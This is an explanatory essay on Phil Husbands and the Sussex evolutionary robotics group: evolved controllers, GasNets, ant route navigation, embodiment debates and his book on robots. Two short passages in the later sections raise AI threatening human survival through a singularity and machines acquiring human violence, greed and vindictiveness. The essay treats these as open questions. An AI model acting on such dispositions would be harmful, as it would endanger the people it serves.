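# Phil Husbands on embodiment, adaptive behaviour and what machine intelligence requires

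## The Sussex group and its case against classical AI, 1989 to 1997

Phil Husbands is a computer scientist at the University of Sussex in England who helped found evolutionary robotics, the design of robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, by repeated selection and random variation. He took a physics degree at Manchester in 1982, worked as a mathematical modeller and a teacher, and developed diagnostic systems for British Gas before moving to Edinburgh in 1986. For his doctorate there, he applied coevolutionary genetic algorithms to planning and scheduling. In these algorithms, several populations of candidate solutions evolve together and affect one another's success. He came to Sussex as a lecturer in AI in 1989, co-founded its Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group in 1992 and led it until 2013. In 1996 he and the neuroscientist Michael O'Shea set up the Centre for Computational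 Neuroscience and Robotics. He became a professor in 2001 and a research professor in 2014.

Husbands did little of the early work alone. He wrote the founding papers with Inman Harvey and Dave Cliff, and Nick Jakobi joined them as a postgraduate. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, the roboticist Floreano credits Cliff, Harvey and Husbands with naming the field. The group started from the view that the purpose of a nervous system is to coordinate perception and action, and so to produce adaptive behaviour, which keeps an animal or robot doing well as its surroundings change. A robot's controller has the same job, and they doubted that people could go on designing such controllers by hand.

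### Cybernetics and the turn to symbols

Husbands also writes the history of his field, and in his account the Sussex approach revived ideas from cybernetics that AI had dropped. His *A brief history of machine intelligence from a British perspective* (2006) gives a large place to cybernetics, the mid-century study of general principles behind behaviour in animals and machines. Its British home was the Ratio Club, which the neurologist John Bates founded in London and which met mostly between 1949 and 1953. Alan Turing was a member, and *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, by Husbands and Holland, reports that the American McCulloch gave the opening talk.

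Another member, the brain researcher Grey Walter, had built two mobile robots with analogue electronic nervous systems by late 1949. These "tortoises" wandered about, reacted to each other and returned to a hutch to recharge. Husbands calls this the first explicit use of mobile robots to study ideas about brain function. Around the same time, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby illustrated a theory of adaptive behaviour with the Homeostat, an electromechanical device capable of a form of learning.

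Husbands dates the change of direction to 1956, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised a workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon demonstrated a program there that solved mathematical problems by symbolic reasoning. This led to classical AI, which treats intelligence as the rule-governed manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. In Husbands's account, classical AI dominated the field and drew it away from biology until the late 1980s.

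The internal model, which the Sussex group came to distrust, also has British roots from before the Dartmouth workshop. By Husbands's own account, McCarthy wanted to use computers to explore an idea of the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008), which Husbands edited with Owen Holland and Michael Wheeler, covers both the symbol-manipulating tradition and the analogue and self-organising one. This history traces the origins of the Sussex work but doesn't establish whether the work was right.

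### A robot in a cluttered room

Suppose a robot has to cross an office full of desks, pillars and people. A classical controller repeatedly reads its sensors, builds a model of where everything is from the readings, uses the model to plan a route, and sends the motors commands to follow it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, called this the sense-model-plan-act architecture. If somebody moves a chair while the robot is planning, the plan will be based on an outdated model of the room. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* (2005), Harvey, writing alone, compares a robot of this kind to a little scientist who watches the world from outside.

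Brooks proposed splitting the controller by behaviour. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, and its wiring forms a complete path from sensors to motors. Once that layer works, the engineer adds another that makes the robot wander, then perhaps one that makes it head for doorways. Each new layer affects the earlier ones only by suppressing or inhibiting them, and the robot has no central map. Such a robot is situated, because it acts in its environment in real time and depends on what it senses there. It is also embodied, because what it does depends on its body, sensors and materials as well as its controller.

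The Sussex researchers agreed with Brooks about classical AI but made a related criticism of his own approach. *Evolution Versus Design* (Husbands and Harvey, 1992) and *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1992) argued that hand design becomes prohibitively difficult as controllers grow, because the designer has to foresee how layers will affect one another, both inside the controller and through the world. When the obstacle-avoiding layer turns the robot, for example, it changes what the doorway-seeking layer senses. Ten modules can interact in 45 pairs and twenty in 190, not counting three-way effects or the influence of the robot's surroundings. Harvey and colleagues thought the designer could either attempt to solve a computationally intractable planning problem or rely on creative insight, which they admired but thought impossible to formalise.

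This was a forecast, and the group later made it more cautiously. The heading in the 1992 paper reads "Interesting robots are too difficult to design". A year later, in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) changed "are" to "may be" and added that nobody should rule out manual design entirely. The argument is weakest on modularity. Engineers routinely build very complicated things by keeping the connections between parts few and narrow, so the argument has force only if good controllers cannot have that structure. The group did not claim to know whether they can. They proposed to let artificial evolution settle whether a controller divides by function, by behaviour or not at all. They pointed to natural evolution as proof that the method can work, though this claim depends heavily on their proviso, "given appropriate resources".

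Cliff and colleagues argued against making the robot learn everything for itself, because newborn animals already have inherited competences. The first Sussex controllers therefore had fixed wiring, and Cliff and colleagues left learning within a robot's lifetime for later.

### What to evolve, and where to start

Brooks wanted to use John Koza's genetic programming techniques to evolve programs in a high-level robot language. Harvey and colleagues disagreed on two grounds.

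One was practical. Every possible controller can be treated as a point on a map, with its score as the height of the ground. If the smallest available change swaps one high-level instruction for another, behaviour changes abruptly and the ground is all cliffs. Changes to low-level parts, such as one connection in a network, give gentler slopes that a blind search can climb. Using high-level instructions also builds in the designer's prejudices about how the job should be done.

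Their other reason concerned the nature of cognition. A program of that sort takes a set of sensor readings and returns a set of motor commands. They thought this "snapshot view" had misled AI for most of its history. They preferred to treat the robot as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time through its own internal activity and outside disturbances. The room is also a dynamical system, and the two disturb each other. They therefore chose networks with feedback loops and delays, in which the effect of a touch on a whisker can depend on what the network was already doing.

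The nodes themselves are simple. In the version that Cliff and colleagues describe, a node adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *x* and compares it with a lower threshold *t*₁ and an upper threshold *t*₂. Apart from the random noise that they also injected, its output is

- 0 if *x* is below *t*₁,
- 1 if *x* is above *t*₂,
- (*x* − *t*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁) in between.

A node can also send a veto, which shuts off another node's ordinary output. The authors modelled the veto on inhibition in invertebrate nervous systems.

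They granted that an ordinary computer can simulate such a network, and that a network can simulate a Turing machine, an abstract step-by-step computer. But they argued that the two need not be equally *evolvable*. This part of their case sets no limit on what computers can do; Husbands took up that question, along with the Church–Turing thesis, some thirty years later. The 1992 scheme also left out chemicals that spread diffusely through the brain. Husbands and others later addressed this with the GasNet, a network whose nodes release a simulated gas.

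A standard genetic algorithm tunes a fixed list of parameters, so the experimenter must know beforehand how large the controller has to be. Harvey had worked out an alternative, the species adaptation genetic algorithm, or SAGA. Its population stays genetically similar, like a species, while descriptions of controllers can grow longer, but only in small steps. Evolution then improves a robot that can already do something. For example, a controller that can cross the office without getting stuck makes a good ancestor for one that finds the door. If the experimenter demanded door-finding from the start, nearly every random controller would fail completely, leaving no basis for selection. Brooks debugged each layer before adding the next for much the same reason.

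### Fifty generations in the office

Harvey and colleagues tried this on a simulated version of a real Sussex robot. The robot was a cylinder with two driven wheels and a trailing castor, and it sensed its surroundings through four whiskers and two bumpers. Its environment was an office with walls, pillars and doorways.

A genetic algorithm works on an *encoding* of the controller, called the genotype, which here is a string of characters. Each node's entry starts with a marker, followed by the node's properties, such as its thresholds, and then its outgoing links. Each link has a code for its type and for how far along the string its target lies. Every controller has an input node for each sensor and two output nodes for each motor, with any number of internal nodes between them. Controllers in the first generation had one internal node or none.

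To evaluate a controller, the computer builds the network from its genotype and lets it drive the simulated robot for a fixed time from a fixed starting point. The score is the robot's final distance from that point. Noise in the simulation makes every run different, so the computer runs each controller several times and uses its worst score as its fitness.

*Selection* gives fitter genotypes more offspring. *Variation* makes the offspring differ from their parents through crossover, in which two parents exchange matching stretches of their strings, and mutation, which flips about one bit per genotype at random. The new generation then goes back to evaluation. With 40 genotypes over 50 generations, the experiment tested roughly 2,000 controllers.

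With early controllers, the robots mostly sat still or crashed. The best later controllers drove them straight at full speed across open floor and rotated them when they met an obstacle. The scoring rule did not mention obstacles, but a robot stuck against a pillar could not travel far. In a harder version, the robots started from random places and scored by the area that their path enclosed. The authors compared two ways of combining scores from different runs. Rewarding the average score produced controllers with good averages but some very poor runs. Rewarding the worst score brought the worst and average scores much closer together.

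The experiment included no hand-designed system for comparison, and a competent programmer could write "drive until you touch something, then turn" in a few lines. The result does counter the worry that low-level parts would need vast populations and a huge number of generations before they did anything useful. But it gives no evidence for the larger claim that evolution overtakes design on hard tasks.

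The authors described one of the evolved networks as looking like a bowl of spaghetti. They suggested that we may not need to understand how an evolved controller works, as long as we can judge how well it behaves. Harvey was less relaxed about this when he spoke to Times Higher Education. Faced with a load of artificially evolved artefacts, he asked, "how will we decide if they are acceptable?"

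### The gap between simulation and reality

The group did all of this in simulation because evolution needs a great many trials and robots are slow. This reliance on simulation gave critics their best objection. Brooks thought it a "near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensors give fuzzy readings and sometimes measure something other than what they are supposed to. Harvey and colleagues had expected the problem and laid down rules that a simulation should be based on careful measurements of the actual robot, be checked against the robot regularly, and include noise at every level.

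Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), put some of those rules to the test. Their robot was the Khepera, a Swiss research machine less than six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured its sensors and motors, fitted equations to the data, and evolved controllers for two tasks. In one the robot had to keep moving around a 50-centimetre square arena with four cylinders in it; in the other it had to approach a desk lamp. The score for the obstacle task was

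*F* = *V*(1 − √*D*),

where *V* is the normalised sum of the wheel speeds and *D* measures how far the robot's turning favoured one side over the whole trial. Fast robots that turned both ways did well.

Each run took 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials, which would take about 11 hours on a real Khepera but took 40 minutes to an hour on the workstation. The researchers ran each task five times at each of three noise levels: none, the level they had measured on the robot, and double that level. They then loaded the 30 resulting controllers into the real robot and scored each one out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely its real behaviour matched the simulation.

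| Task | Noise in simulation | Average quality | Average match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The simulation with measured noise scored best in every column. But each row covered only five controllers, and the authors awarded the marks subjectively, so the individual failures are more persuasive than the averages. One controller from the noiseless simulation circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things on the side where its controller was blind. Another controller, from the double-noise simulation, found the lamp almost perfectly in simulation,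 but the real Khepera jittered on the spot. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both its light readings were slightly too low to drive it forward, and in simulation only the exaggerated noise had raised them enough.

That second failure counts against the group's earlier suggestion that adding more noise than they had measured might help a controller cope with the simulation's errors. Jakobi and colleagues reported "inconclusive" support for the idea. They had used a simple noise distribution and ignored differences between individual sensors. The kind of noise turned out to matter as well as the amount. Meeden (1998) found in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* that some groups of sensors err together, and that simulating these shared errors improved the transfer to real robots.

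So Brooks's near certainty was wrong, at least for a small, precise robot with simple senses. Jakobi and colleagues limited their claim to that case. They had already had trouble simulating the interference between the Khepera's infrared and light readings, and they expected careful simulation to become impractical quickly as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complicated. The problem was pressing for vision, for which Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing The Light*, had turned to equipment that let controllers evolve in the real world with a real camera. By 1997 the group's overview, *Evolutionary Robotics*, also reported a real robot whose controller had evolved directly in hardware, and *Artificial Evolution* (Husbands, Harvey, Cliff and colleagues, 1997) presented the method to psychologists and neuroscientists as a possible "new path" for AI.

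## Experiments with evolved robots, model agents and ants, 1994 to 2021

In 1994 Harvey and colleagues built equipment that could evolve controllers unattended, using a robot with a real camera. The robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres across, hung from an overhead gantry whose motors moved it around a dark arena as if it had a left and a right wheel. Its camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, and rotating the mirror changed the robot's direction of view. After each trial the equipment returned the robot to its starting point and tested the next controller.

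### Two patches of light

The camera produced an image of 64 by 64 pixels, but the controller's network received only three numbers from it. Each number was the average brightness of 25 pixels in a circular patch of the image, on a scale from 0 to 15. The genotype specified the size and position of the three patches, which evolved together with the network's wiring. Testing each generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half.

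The researchers started with an easy target, a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide that the robot had to approach. They then used a strip 22 centimetres wide. In the last task, a paper triangle and a paper rectangle of the same width and height hung on one wall, and the robot gained points for approaching the triangle and lost points for going near the rectangle. Starting from a population that could already find the narrow strip, evolution took about 15 generations to produce controllers that reached the triangle from all four starting positions.

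The best of these controllers used only two of its three patches. It drove the robot straight ahead when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and turned it otherwise. A robot facing the dark wall therefore rotated until the edge of a target fell on patch 2, then moved forward. If the target was the rectangle, its image grew until it covered both patches, and the robot turned away towards the triangle. The triangle's image also grew, but the patches were placed so that a slight turn took patch 1 off the triangle while patch 2 stayed on it, and the robot kept moving forward with little interruption.

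As the robot moves, the two shapes make two brightness readings change differently, and the controller steers by that difference. No part of the network represents a triangle, which is good evidence that telling shapes apart need not involve an internal description of them. The result is not evidence that the robot could recognise triangles in general, since it only ever had to deal with two pieces of paper on a dark wall.

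Other controllers from the same project did better than their training suggested in some situations and worse in others. One that had evolved to find the narrow strip also followed a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena. Others chased spots of reflected light on the walls. Controllers that had evolved in daylight worked badly at night under artificial light, and vice versa, until the team screened the arena. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The fast successes came from clones of one controller that the researchers had picked by eye because it did something interesting.

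### Networks with gas

In the next experiment, reported in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (1998), Husbands, Smith and colleagues kept the gantry robot and the two shapes but added spotlights that switched on and off at random, so the brightness at any point could vary by up to 100%. They also introduced the GasNet, an artificial neural network that includes a simulated gas. Most artificial neural networks send signals only along connections, much as textbooks once described neurons as communicating only at synapses, the points where they almost touch. But some neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes and changes the behaviour of neurons not connected to the source. The GasNet's simulated gas is a loose abstraction of this process.

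At time step *n*, the output of node *i* in a GasNet is

*O*ᵢ(*n*) = tanh[*k*ᵢ(*n*) × (Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *O*ⱼ(*n* − 1) + *I*ᵢ(*n*)) + *b*ᵢ].

The sum runs over the nodes that connect to node *i*, and each weight *w* is either +1 or −1. *I* is any input from the camera, *b* is a fixed bias, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. The gas changes *k*, which sets how steeply the node responds. A modest input pushes the output close to its limit when *k* is 4, but has little effect when *k* is 0.25. A negative *k* reverses the response.

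Each node has a position on a plane. Evolution determines whether the node emits one of two gases, and whether its own activity or gas from another node triggers the release. At a distance *d* from the emitting node, the concentration is

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−2*d*/*r*) × *T*(*t*)

inside a radius *r*, and zero outside it. *T* rises steadily from 0 to 1 while the node is emitting and falls again afterwards, at a rate that evolution also sets. A node's *k* can take any of eleven values between −4 and 4. Gas 1 moves it up this list from an inherited default and gas 2 moves it down, in proportion to the concentration. Gas 2 at a concentration of 0.5, for example, takes *k* about halfway from its default position to the bottom of the list.

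The controllers evolved in what Jakobi called a minimal simulation. He modelled only the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour depended on, and varied everything else at random from trial to trial so that controllers could not exploit the simulation's inaccuracies. All the successful controllers then worked on the real robot. The simulation was fast enough for the team to repeat the process 40 times, with and without gas and under two wiring schemes. In the "segments" scheme, a node connects to every node within a wedge-shaped area. In the "points" scheme, it connects to the node nearest each of four chosen points.

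| Wiring scheme | Gas | Mean generations to reliable success | Fastest run | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | On | 1,305 | 300 | 3,100 |
| Segments | Off | 3,305 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Points | On | 970 | 200 | 2,300 |
| Points | Off | 5,340 | 900 | 10,000 (stopped) |

The team evaluated 100 new controllers in each generation, so success under the segments scheme took about 130,000 evaluations with gas and 330,000 without. Under the points scheme the figures were 97,000 and 534,000, but the second is too low because four of the ten runs still had no reliable controller when the team stopped them.

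*Evolving Robot Behaviours with Diffusing Gas Networks*, an earlier Husbands paper, put the saving over conventional networks at roughly tenfold. Gas probably accounts for only part of that saving, because the older Sussex networks needed about 6,000 generations for the triangle task, more than the new networks needed on average even with the gas off. Switching the gas off and changing nothing else gives a better estimate of its contribution, a factor of about 2.5 under one wiring scheme and at least 5.5 under the other.

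The successful GasNets were small and took their visual input from a few pixels. More than 100 relied on one or both of two closely related strategies. One strategy used two pixels, one above the other. As the robot swung towards the triangle, the wide base lit the lower pixel well before the narrower part lit the upper one, whereas a rectangle lit both at nearly the same time. In one controller, the triangle's sequence caused a release of gas that locked the network into a wide forward curve, and the robot reached its target without using the camera again. Elsewhere in the same network, two nodes exchanged gas in a cycle that interrupted the right wheel once every eight time steps, which bent the robot's path.

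Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, compared evolved controllers with and without gas. They concluded that gas gave an advantage because it can alter a node's behaviour quickly or slowly, which allows a wide range of time courses to evolve. By 2006 researchers were also considering whether the advantage came from the modulation itself or from the flexible coupling between two signalling systems that share the same space.

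In *GasNets and CTRNNs*, Magg and Philippides therefore tried a task that needs no internal clock. In this task, devised by Randall Beer, an agent slides along the floor of a simulated room, senses falling objects through seven rays, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. They compared GasNets with continuous-time recurrent neural networks, a standard type with finely adjustable connection weights. The standard networks averaged a score of 0.99 and needed about 100 generations. The GasNets averaged 0.88 after almost all of the 200 generations allowed, or 0.78 with the gas off.

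Coarse weights accounted for much of this gap. When Magg and Philippides gave fully connected GasNets finely adjustable weights, the average rose to 0.95, and the same networks without gas reached 0.97. On this task, gas clearly helped only the networks with coarse weights. GasNets seem to evolve readily where rhythm and timing matter, a narrower advantage than the 1998 results suggested.

### Tortoises, iguanas and minimal cognition

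Beer's task is an example of minimal cognition, the simplest behaviour that researchers call cognitive. Dale and Husbands (2010), in *The Evolution of Reaction-diffusion Controllers for Minimally Cognitive Agents*, evolved controllers for minimally cognitive agents from reaction-diffusion systems, which are much less like brains than neural networks are. In these systems, chemicals react with one another as they spread, and their concentrations form patterns that change over time. Unlike a GasNet, which adds a diffusing chemical to a wired network, a reaction-diffusion controller has no wires, so it bears more directly on whether minimal cognition requires anything like a network of neurons.

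No living animal works like this agent, and some researchers thought that was a serious fault. Webb (2009), in *Animals Versus Animats*, had asked the previous year why people who study artificial animals, or "animats", do not "model the real iguana". She argued that such simulations must model a particular animal if they are to matter to biology. If a simulated cricket turns the wrong way, a biologist can compare it with a real cricket and reject the model. An invented creature has no real counterpart to be compared with, and Webb suspected that inventing one was often a convenient way to put off the test. Her main example was Beer's work.

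Some of the replies partly agreed with her. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, agreed that talk of "synthesis" had sometimes obscured that the field was building models. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, welcomed the critique but thought a model could be relevant to biology in many ways besides closely matching one species.

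In *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, Husbands accepted that most modelling should probably be of Webb's kind. His counterexample was Grey Walter's robot tortoises, which had two artificial neurons each and resembled no particular animal. They behaved in surprisingly intricate ways at a time when most people thought that complex behaviour required many neurons. Husbands calls such a model an existence proof, meaning that one working case is enough to cast doubt on a claim that something is necessary. He defended Beer's agent as a toy model, of the kind that physicists use to try out methods on something tractable. Beer had described it as "mental calisthenics", and other researchers had since begun to develop similar models alongside experiments on human perception.

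Husbands also had an example from his own work, a model of how nitric oxide spreads from made-up neural structures, which he published with Philippides and O'Shea in 2000. Experimenters then wrote to them, puzzled that they had seen meshes of very fine nitric-oxide-producing fibres in real brains, although a fibre that thin is a poor source of the gas. A second model, in 2005, showed that many of these fibres together could produce a strong, well-centred signal, and by 2008 experiments had found evidence that fibres do act together in this way.

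This is a good answer to the charge that abstract models never lead to anything, but a weaker defence of wholly invented agents. The nitric oxide model used the few measurements available, and its value became clear when experimenters checked its prediction, which is close to what Webb was asking for. Husbands also argued that biologists must consider abstract models relevant because leading biology journals publish them. Publication shows that biologists find the models interesting, but not that any given model has taught them something about animals. The existence proof is his stronger argument, and it also applies to the evolved robots, as long as nobody takes them to show how animals do the same task.

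### An ant without a map

Researchers can check the group's work on ant navigation against real ants. Many ants learn long routes between nest and food by sight, despite small brains and low-resolution eyes. In earlier models of insect homing, the insect matched its current view to a remembered snapshot of its goal. Modellers extended this to routes by using a series of snapshots as waypoints, but the ant then has to decide when to store a snapshot and recognise when it has reached a waypoint.

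*A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* (Baddeley, Graham and colleagues, 2012) does without waypoints. An ant's eyes are fixed in its head and it mostly walks in the direction it is facing, so a view from the route also indicates which way to go. On its first trip home, the simulated ant relies on path integration, a running estimate of the nest's direction and distance based on its own movements, and learns views along the way. Later it stops, turns on the spot to scan its surroundings, and takes a 10-centimetre step in whichever direction looks most familiar before scanning again.

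In the first tests, the ant had a perfect memory. At every heading, the program compared the current view with each stored view, pixel by pixel, and summed the squared differences. It then chose the heading with the smallest total. The simulated world contained only objects that the ant could see as silhouettes against the sky. Baddeley and colleagues trained the ant on three routes and had it retrace each three times, with some random error in its steering. It reached the nest on eight of the nine attempts. On the ninth, a tussock of grass filled its view and drew it off the route.

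No ant could plausibly store every view, so the team then replaced the memory with a two-layer neural network. They trained it with a rule called Infomax, which adjusts the connections so that the network's output carries as much information as possible about its input. The network receives the views in the order the ant met them and keeps no separate copy of any. Its output measures how familiar a new view is. Simulated ants could learn routes this way too.

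The routes had several features that biologists had observed in desert ants. An ant that had learned the way home could not use that knowledge to go the other way, and it could join the route at any point. The model also suggests a purpose for the looping walks that new foragers make around the nest. Without these walks in its training, the simulated ant overshot the nest and kept going, because it had no memory of looking back towards the nest from the far side. When they were included, it circled and searched close to the nest.

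In this model, the ant has no map and never works out where it is along the route. It uses a view to answer, in the paper's words, "what should I do?" and not "where am I?" This is a real but limited success for the Sussex view of intelligence, because the ant still depends on path integration, an internal estimate of where the nest lies, for the training run. Familiarity also does not help it find a shortcut across ground it has never seen.

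Later research has supported the idea. *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory* (2016) compared perfect memory, Infomax and a model of the mushroom body, a structure in the insect brain, on 15 routes of about eight metres. All three recovered usable directions from positions slightly off the trained route. According to *Opponent processes in visual memories* (2020), models based on familiarity explain a variety of ant behaviour, fit what is known of insect brain circuits, and work best at the low resolution of insect eyes. *Adaptive Route Memory Sequences for Insect-Inspired Visual Route Navigation* (2024) continues this work with the aim of using it in robots.

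### Circuits on a real chip

In the experiments described so far, a conventional computer ran the evolved network. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved the electronics themselves. Their chip, built in Heidelberg, holds a 16 by 16 array of configurable transistors. The genetic algorithm set each transistor's electrical dimensions and connections. Sensor readings entered the chip as voltages, and motor commands left it the same way. Nobody had evolved a robot controller at the level of single analogue components before.

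The robot was 13 centimetres across, with six infrared sensors and a deliberately poor camera that delivered ten small, noisy frames a second. The chip received only five visual inputs, and what they measured evolved along with the circuit. During evolution, the real chip controlled a simulated robot in a simulated arena. The circuits then worked on the physical robot, which could find a red and black paper target in an arena where obstacles hid the target from most positions. Other circuits on the chip learned to recognise spoken commands, so a person could switch the robot between behaviours. In comparative experiments, circuits evolved more easily on the transistor array than on the alternatives.

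A circuit that evolves on one patch of silicon can come to depend on the physical peculiarities of that patch. Selection favours whatever works there, including properties that an engineer would treat as defects, so the same design may do worse elsewhere on the chip. To address this, Garvie and colleagues evolved some circuits under the requirement that they work in several areas. There is a trade-off, because the more a controller gains from the quirks of its material, the harder it is to copy. Husbands later cited these circuits, more speculatively, as a hint that some physical processes behind behaviour may not be computable.

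### Embodied dynamics and the problem of scale

In 2021 Husbands and eight colleagues reviewed the group's recent robotics in a paper subtitled *Exploiting Embodied Dynamics*. The transistor circuits and the insect-inspired navigation were two of its four case studies. They argued that the physical behaviour of a body, its surroundings and even the material of its controller can help produce intelligent behaviour, so the controller has less to compute than classical AI researchers supposed. The gantry robot and the ant that finds its direction by turning around both fit this description.

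But all of these tasks are small. In 1994 the robot drove up to a paper triangle, and in 2020 it searched for sheets of coloured paper in a plywood box 114 centimetres long. The Sussex group had predicted that the value of evolution would become clear once robots were too complicated for people to design, and none of these experiments involves a robot that complicated. Husbands's defence of toy models explains why a researcher might begin with small tasks, but not why the tasks were still small after a quarter of a century.

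The solutions give some reason to doubt that they would scale. Two pixels are enough to pick out a triangle because it is wider at the bottom than at the top, and ants can navigate by familiarity because they face the way they walk. In each case evolution or the researchers found a regularity that removed most of the problem. There may be no such regularity in planning a journey through unfamiliar country or reasoning about something that can't be sensed, and these experiments did not test either.

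## General intelligence, superintelligence and the need for a body, 2002 to 2026

In *Robots* (2021), a short book for general readers, Husbands considers how intelligent machines might become. The book answers questions about the history, workings and uses of robots, and has one chapter on intelligence, superintelligence and cyborgs. His earlier writing for wide audiences includes *Robot Futures* (2002), a two-page review of Rodney Brooks's book *Flesh and Machines*, and the robotics chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

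### The singularity and more immediate problems

The "singularity" is a hypothetical moment when AI overtakes human mental abilities and then keeps improving explosively, perhaps enough to threaten human survival. Dąbek (2025), in *Phil Husbands, Roboty*, a review of the Polish edition of Husbands's book, reports that Husbands considers this problem less serious than some people believe, mainly because there is no convincing evidence that the singularity is near. Oxford University Press, in its description of the book, says a little more cautiously that the singularity "may not be something to worry about".

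His reason concerns timing and doesn't rule out superintelligent machines. Husbands discusses separately whether they are inevitable. His reason rests on the evidence available in 2021, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. A singularity would require AI to speed up its own development, which most tests of ability do not measure, but anyone who holds the same view in 2026 still needs to make a new argument for it.

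Husbands was also fairly relaxed about cyborgs, people whose bodies include robotic parts. He wrote that almost all existing uses were medical, beneficial and suitably regulated. In places he looks much further ahead. Barrett (2023) mentions in *ROBOTS*, the notes to a podcast interview, that Husbands read from a vignette in the book about robotics 600 years from now. Dąbek found his treatment of the future brief and reluctant. Husbands appears to have written nothing for general readers about large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

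In *Roboty* (2023), the Polish edition of the book, Husbands gives about seven pages to the singularity and superintelligence and 44 to the chapters on work and ethics, which suggests he thought work and ethics mattered more. He asks whether robots will take people's jobs and whether society should let them, and discusses their use by armies, hospitals and schools.

Husbands defines robot ethics broadly. Dąbek notes that he includes both the conduct of people who make and use robots and the problem of building moral principles into the machines, which writers on the subject often separate. Husbands estimated that 13 to 15 million robots were in regular use in 2019. He thought the ethical questions had become urgent because robots with some autonomy and primitive intelligence were arriving on roads, in homes and in armed forces. If a delivery robot knocked somebody down, the owner, the manufacturer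 and the programmer might each blame the others, and a court would have to decide between them however unintelligent the robot was.

According to Dąbek, Husbands believes that such robots should themselves bear social and moral responsibility. But Dąbek quotes no sentence saying so, and the matter appears as a question in the book's table of contents, so this may not be his settled view. Dąbek also complains that Husbands leaves many of his ethical questions unanswered.

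One of these questions is whether machines with human-like intelligence and self-awareness, if people ever build them to live among us, will inevitably acquire our violence, greed and vindictiveness. Dąbek thinks it could go either way, since AI learns from human data that contain both good and bad attitudes. The worry remains even if one doubts the singularity, because a machine could pick up bad habits from people well before it was more intelligent than they are.

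### Three claims about bodies

People often take the Sussex experiments to support the general claim that intelligence needs a body. That claim can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence: that animal-like behaviour needs a body, that general intelligence needs one, or that a mind needs one.

Husbands's work supports the claim about animal-like behaviour most strongly. The simulated ant could steer by familiarity because its eyes pointed the way it walked, and the gantry robot told two shapes apart by moving. In *20 years after the embodied mind*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2013) collects more striking cases from other laboratories, in which the body does work that a controller would otherwise have to do. A "passive dynamic walker" is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor. A trout holds its place in a stream by exploiting the eddies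 around its body, and even a dead trout can do this for a while.

Even here, "needs" may be too strong, because many of the Sussex controllers evolved with simulated bodies, and in its 2021 review the group claimed only that physical dynamics can help.

Husbands's experiments do not establish that general intelligence needs a body, and his popular writing doesn't clearly assert it. According to Dąbek's account of the book, it judges that machines still had a long way to go before they matched human intelligence, but this leaves open whether they would need bodies to do so. The closest thing to an argument that they would is the Sussex group's starting point, that nervous systems exist to coordinate perception and action. The neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert, whom Müller quotes, goes further and says that brains exist only to produce adaptable and complex movements. Even if Wolpert is right about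 why brains evolved, it doesn't follow that a brain can do nothing else, or that only something with the same history could do what it does.

Whether a mind needs a body depends on what counts as a mind. If a mind must have experience, or purposes of its own, then performance on tasks will not answer the question. Husbands and Rodriguez-Vergara's 2026 argument about agency is much more relevant to this question than to what machines can accomplish.

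Müller makes a similar distinction between three theses. The empirical thesis is that thought, feeling and body are inseparable in humans and other natural agents. The engineering thesis is that using the body is a good way to build certain artificial agents. The conceptual thesis is that cognition cannot exist without a body. He accepts the empirical thesis and, at least in many cases, the engineering one, but thinks the conceptual thesis is probably false. His most useful observation is that the three are logically independent, so examples such as walking machines and trout, however many there are, cannot prove that a body is necessary.

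### What systems without bodies can do

Testing whether general intelligence needs a body requires a definition of general intelligence. Müller describes a measure from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, by which an agent is intelligent if it achieves its goals in its environment, and more intelligent if it can do so in more environments. Disembodied systems have made considerable progress by that measure.

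Mathematics supplies the clearest cases, because a proof concerns things nobody can see or touch. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed grows only polynomially with the size of the table for the determinant, but not for the permanent. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

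A month earlier, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

These results do not vindicate classical AI, since the models learned from data and nobody wrote out their reasoning as rules. But Lean checks the proofs by applying fixed rules to symbols, which is close to how classical AI worked.

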